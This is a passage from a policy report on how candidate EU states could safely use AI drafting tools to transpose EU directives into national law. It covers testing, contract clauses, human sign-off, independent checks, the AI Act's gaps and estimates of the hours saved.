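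| Number and term checkers | Catch changed figures and inconsistent terms, but not a lost "average" | Catch figures that are not in the source | Catch missing figures and terms | Only as good as the glossary |
| Back-translation | Catches reversed duties and lost negations, with false alarms | Catches added sentences, but not false references already in the source | Catches missing words and sentences | Weak, because the wrong term often comes back as the right one |
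| Quality estimation | Partial; the best tool found 44% of errors in one test | Partial for added text; does not look up references | Partial | Probably weak |
| Second language model | Partial, with many shared errors | Useful if it has the cited texts | Useful for finding gaps that a lawyer can confirm | Weak, because it may share the misunderstanding |
| Executable code | Strong for calculations, if a lawyer checks the results | Weak | Catches gaps and conflicts between rules, but not a duty that nobody coded | Weak, though writing the code can expose a disagreement |

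## What should a candidate state require before a machine-drafted text becomes law?

A candidate state should test any drafting tool in its own language, have a named lawyer compare each provision with the directive, and keep records that let officials trace an error years later. Almost no rules now in force require this. On rough assumptions, a ministry that did all of it would still keep about a third of the time the tool saves.

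### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The AI Act places its strictest duties, such as human oversight and record-keeping, on a list of "high-risk" uses. One is AI that helps a judicial authority interpret the law or apply it to the facts of a case. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive and this entry mainly concerns courts. Even a competition authority that decides a case falls outside it, so a ministry that drafts a bill almost certainly does too. The same model would therefore be high-risk when a judge uses it to interpret a statute but not when a ministry uses it to write one.

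The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the Commission has no formal timetable for adopting them, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026). Rangone and Megale (2025) had already concluded in *Risks Without Rights?* that the Act's list of high-risk uses omits lawmaking. They doubt that the Commission could add lawmaking on its own, because it may add uses only within the areas already listed. The nearest area, "democratic processes", covers elections and referendums.

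The Act does require public bodies and companies to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty could cover a law published in an official journal. However, Rangone and Megale point out that it no longer applies after human review or editorial control, so a quick reading in the ministry might be enough to avoid it.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act without adding lawmaking to the high-risk list. It postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public authorities that already have high-risk systems by then get until 2 August 2030. The regulation also requires organisations to support their staff's knowledge of AI, where they previously had to ensure it.

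Most of the EU AI Act does not yet bind a candidate state. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Act applies to suppliers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. According to the law firm Cooley, it also covers systems whose output people use in the EU. A table of concordance sent to Brussels might count as such output, but the Act would impose few obligations on it while drafting stays off the high-risk list.

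### National rules and international guidelines

Albania has no AI-specific law and no AI regulator, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Albania*. CMS expects formal drafting of a law based on the AI Act to begin only after 2026, but AKSHI expected parliament to adopt one by the end of this year.

Albania's government adopted standards for the use of AI in Decision 479 of July 2024. *Transparency in Enacting Legal Acts on AI Usage* (Mazelliu, 2025) finds these standards too vague. The decision requires that people be able to correct a system's wrong results, but it does not provide for an assessment of the system's impact. The cabinet also adopted it by a fast-track procedure without consulting interested parties.

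Mazelliu proposes public consultation and regulatory impact assessment as remedies. Consultation has achieved little so far, since nobody commented on the government's digital strategy during the few weeks it was open for consultation. People may comment more if the government publishes something specific, such as the errors its module made in a test.

Candidate states already have duties that apply whoever drafts the law, such as Moldova's table of concordance and declaration of compatibility. SIGMA, a joint programme of the OECD and the EU, scores governments in the region on this work. Its *Government capability for aligning national legislation with the European Union acquis*, which uses 2021 data for Albania, gives all six governments full marks for their rules. Albania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine also get full marks for using tables of concordance, while Serbia gets half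 marks and Kosovo none. Only North Macedonia scores any points for translating EU law. The scores for using tables don't measure whether the tables are right.

SIGMA is not known to have issued guidance on AI in law-drafting. It advised earlier applicants to use qualified drafters, coordinate between ministries, hold consultations and carry out impact assessments, and this advice still applies.

Parliaments have more specific advice, including guidelines by more than 20 parliamentary scholars and practitioners, published by the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2024). The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU, 2024), an organization of national parliaments, recommends small pilots and robust human oversight. Its *Risks and challenges for parliaments* also calls for expert validation of every output, systems that outsiders can audit and rules on disclosing AI use. It advises extreme caution about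 AI in core legislative systems.

No known guideline sets a maximum error rate for a drafting tool. The IPU suggests measuring the accuracy of AI-drafted amendments and the time people take to review them. It also suggests measuring the percentage of amendments that need minimal human intervention, which is risky because careless review would also raise that percentage.

Rangone and Megale divide AI uses in lawmaking by how directly they affect decisions. They recommend human oversight, transparency and public data for drafting, but think a public register of AI uses could be enough for support tasks such as automatic translation. That is too lenient for candidate states, because no national drafter rereads a translated regulation.

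### Before the ministry relies on a tool

The ministry should test the tool in the ministry's own language, on directives it has already transposed and for which its lawyers have unpublished correct answers. Tables of concordance that lawyers have corrected after comments from the Commission are a good source of these answers.

The ministry should set the test's pass mark in advance. Suppose lawyers grade the tool on 300 provisions and reject it if it makes more than three critical errors, such as a lost exception or a reversed duty. If errors are independent, a tool that gets 3% of provisions critically wrong would pass only about 2% of the time, while one that gets 0.5% wrong would pass about 93% of the time. The second tool would still average one critical error in a law of 200 provisions, so the ministry should keep checking a tool that it starts using after a pass.

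Preparing the answers would take two lawyers about half an hour each per provision, or 300 hours in total. Grading the tool's output would take another 75 hours. The ministry would have to grade again whenever the model changed, but it could reuse the answers. Neither the supplier nor the agency that operates the tool should run the test. In Albania, AKSHI runs the module and, according to CMS, also oversees algorithmic systems in the public administration. The justice ministry or a university would be a better choice.

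The contract has to let the ministry test each model version before relying on it. A version-freeze clause names the exact version, bans unannounced changes and requires the supplier to keep that version running until the ministry has tested its successor. A small state is unlikely to get these terms from OpenAI or Google, but it often buys from a company that builds on their models. It can require that company to give six months' notice of a model change, keep a second tested model ready and pay for testing the replacement. To freeze a version completely, the ministry has to run the model on its own computers.

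The contract should include an exit clause that gives the state ownership of the glossary, approved translations, prompts, logs and test results, and requires the supplier to hand them over in open formats. An audit clause should let the state auditor see where the supplier stores drafts, who can read them and who has changed the tool's standing instructions. It should also let the government publish the price, which AKSHI has withheld. Rangone and Megale recommend that public authorities prefer open-source tools and justify any other choice.

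The procurement agency would write these clauses and the state auditor would enforce them. They may raise the price or deter some bidders, though there are no known figures for either effect. No clause can override an order like the one that cut off Anthropic's models in June, so the ministry should also work without the tool for one week a year. Drafting would be slower that week, but the ministry would learn whether its staff can still do the work.

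### Sorting provisions and keeping records

Before drafting starts, the responsible lawyer should sort the provisions by how much harm an error would do, so that lawyers don't waste time checking harmless text as closely as the rest. Sorting takes a minute or two per provision.

| Possible harm | Provisions | Check before the bill goes to parliament |
|---|---|---|
| High | Penalties, individual rights, duties on people and companies, time limits for appeals, and all official translations of regulations | A lawyer compares the text with the source before seeing the model's assessment, and a second body repeats the check |
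| Medium | Powers and procedures of public authorities | A lawyer compares the text with the source and looks up each reference |
| Low | Reports to the Commission, entry into force, lists of repealed acts | Software checks the references and numbers, and a lawyer reads the result |

A definition belongs in the same group as whichever provision using it would do the most harm if wrong. If "operator" appears in an article on fines, an error in its definition could lead to the wrong company being fined. The lawyer should also count the harm of rules that are too strict, such as a working-time limit that keeps a farmer from working enough hours during the harvest. A model should not do the sorting, because it could misread a provision and then classify it as harmless.

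For each provision, the ministry should also record the model version, settings, prompts, source passages with their dates, the model's output and every later change. The software can save nearly all of this automatically. When an error is found, officials can use the record to find other provisions that came from the same model and the same outdated source. The ministry should keep the record as long as the law is in force, and should store it on its own computers because the prompts may reveal unpublished policy.

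### A named lawyer and an independent check

A lawyer-linguist should sign each provision, with their name on record, to confirm that they have compared the national text with the source and can explain why the provision is there. If no one person knows both the languages and the national law well enough, a linguist and a lawyer should sign together.

The ministry should regularly test the officials who sign off on drafts by planting mistakes in the text. A colleague has to keep a list of the planted mistakes and remove them all before the bill goes to cabinet.

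Another body should then check the high-harm provisions without seeing the ministry's grades. Moldova's Centre for Legal Approximation already does similar work and could take this on. The Centre's software should use a different model from the drafting tool, but a person must also compare the texts, because different models make many of the same errors. The government should ask whether GPT@EC runs on the same model as its own tool.

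### In parliament and afterwards

The government should attach to each bill a short note listing which provisions a model translated, drafted or only checked, who signed them, and which warnings remain unresolved. Members of parliament could then question the minister about the provisions that matter, and a judge who later reads the explanatory memorandum would know whether a model wrote it. Parliaments elsewhere have already considered machine-drafted texts, including, according to the OECD, a 2023 resolution in California and a Costa Rican bill on regulating AI.

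The note would take an hour or so to write. The larger drawback is that the opposition may use it to attack a good bill. A government that hides the model's role would probably face a worse attack if someone discovered it later.

If parliament amends a provision where an error could cause serious harm, a lawyer should compare it with the directive again before the final vote. Rangone and Megale warn that AI-written amendments can alter a provision's meaning, and that Italian legislators often approve amendments collectively without a compulsory impact assessment.

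After the law takes effect, a body outside the drafting ministry should check a random sample of provisions in the published text. This could show how many errors the earlier checks missed, including any introduced by late amendments. Checking 12 provisions from each of 60 acts a year would give a sample of 720. If none had a critical error and errors were independent, the government could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.4% of all its provisions had one.

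The state should have a fast procedure for correcting errors. The justice ministry could propose a correction within 30 days of the discovery, and a parliamentary committee could approve corrections of obvious slips, such as a wrong article number. Any correction that changes someone's rights or duties should still go to a full vote. The correction should protect people who relied on the printed text, as the Court of Justice did for the two Romanian companies in *On Air Media*. Officials would then use the drafting records to look for the same mistake in other laws.

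### One directive, counted in hours

Suppose a directive has 10,000 words and 120 provisions, of which 40 are high-harm, 50 medium and 30 low. The translation speeds below come from Stefaniak's small test with Commission translators. The other times are assumptions, which a ministry should replace with its own measurements.

For each provision, a lawyer working by hand spends 20 minutes on the table of concordance, 30 minutes on drafting and 10 minutes on legal revision. With the tool, the lawyer spends 10 minutes checking each row of the table and 12 minutes correcting each draft provision. Under the full regime, signing takes 20 minutes for a high-harm provision, 10 for a medium-harm one and four for a low-harm one. The independent body spends 15 minutes on each high-harm provision and 10 on each of 30 software warnings.

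| Task | By hand | Tool with ordinary revision | Tool with the full regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the directive | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| Table of concordance | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Drafting the national text | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| Legal revision or signing | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Sorting, preparing sources, records and the note to parliament | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Independent check | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Sample after enactment | 0 | 0 | 6 |
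| Total hours | 133 | 73 | 110 |

The tool saves 60 hours per directive, but complying with the regime takes 37. Testing the tool takes another 375 hours in the first year, or about six hours for each of 60 acts. The ministry therefore saves about 17 hours per directive in the first year and up to 23 in later years.

If staff each work 1,600 hours a year, 60 such acts would need about five full-time staff by hand and four under the regime. This saving is useful for a small ministry, but far too small to make translators and lawyers unnecessary, which is what Rama promised. It also doesn't shorten the wait for other ministries or parliament.

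### If the checks use up the time saved

Meeting these requirements could easily take more time than the tool saves. If checking the model's table and draft took 50% longer than assumed, the saving would disappear. The net saving is especially small for official translations of regulations, because editing machine output saves only about four hours per 10,000 words and a lawyer-linguist has to revise the text whether a person or a machine translated it.

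If a ministry measures its hours and finds that the tool saves no time on a task, it should stop using the tool for that task. It can also drop checks that never find errors, but it should drop the independent check on high-harm provisions last, because that check is the best protection against an error the ministry's own lawyers have already accepted.

Heavy requirements could also drive officials to use chatbots in secret. *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026) reports that such spontaneous, unregulated use, or "shadow AI", is already part of how AI has spread in French public administrations. An official who pastes a draft into a private account leaves no record and may disclose the text to a supplier. The approved tool should therefore be easier to use than a private one, with very light checks on text that could do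 little harm. Officials should also be able to report using another tool without being punished.

### If human drafts face no such test

A strict test for machine drafts is hard to justify when ministries have never measured their human drafters' error rate. People also write defective laws. An EU report found an Albanian law on concessions and public-private partnerships only partially aligned with the acquis, according to Euronews Albania's *EU Report*. If a tool made fewer errors than the ministry's drafters, extra checks on the tool alone could push work back to those less accurate drafters.

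Stricter rules for the tool than for human drafters still make sense at first, because one model can repeat the same misreading in 60 acts and can't explain afterwards how it understood the directive. But the ministry should include human drafts in the sample it reviews after enactment, without telling the reviewers which drafts are human. If the human drafts turn out worse, the checks should apply to both. If the tool does at least as well as the human drafters over a few years, the ministry could relax the rules for medium-harm provisions.

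### If the administration is too small

Montenegro or North Macedonia may not have enough lawyers who know both EU law and the national language to sign every provision. SIGMA's translation scores suggest that most governments in the region were short of capacity even before these rules were proposed. If lawyers signed provisions without properly checking them, the requirement would do harm, because parliament would still trust their signatures.

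A shortage of lawyers is a reason not to produce drafts faster than people can read them. A small ministry should put its lawyers on the high-harm provisions and leave most of the low-harm text to software. If it can't review even the high-harm provisions, it should adopt fewer acts that year or ask for a transition period. That may delay accession and hurt people who would benefit from membership. Some delay is still worth accepting for rules on fines or appeals, because a mistake there can punish innocent people.

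### What the Commission could supply to every candidate

Much of the preparation is the same in every country, so the Commission could do it once. For each directive, it could publish a checked list of duties, options and definitions, with the current text and any corrections marked. If eight candidate states would each spend 20 hours on such a list, a shared one would save about 140 hours per directive overall. Lawyers in each country would still have to match the duties to their own law.

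The Commission could also supply test directives with expert answers, model contract clauses and a shared register of errors that drafting tools have made. It should give the test answers to governments in confidence and replace them regularly so that suppliers cannot train models on them. Sartor and Dal Pont's proposal to compare all the national transpositions of a directive would also help candidates if the Commission gave them access to the results.

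Candidates could share the software as well. The IPU suggests that parliaments jointly build an open-source drafting assistant, which would help those that could not afford to build one alone. Countries with the same or very similar languages could also split the testing.

SIGMA or a group of candidate states would be a better host for the independent check than the Commission, with lawyer-linguists on loan from member states that have been through accession. The Commission should not run the check because it also judges the candidates' progress, and a government might hide its doubts about a draft from the body that decides whether it is good enough. National lawyers would still have to sign the provisions, because they know how their own courts and authorities will apply them.
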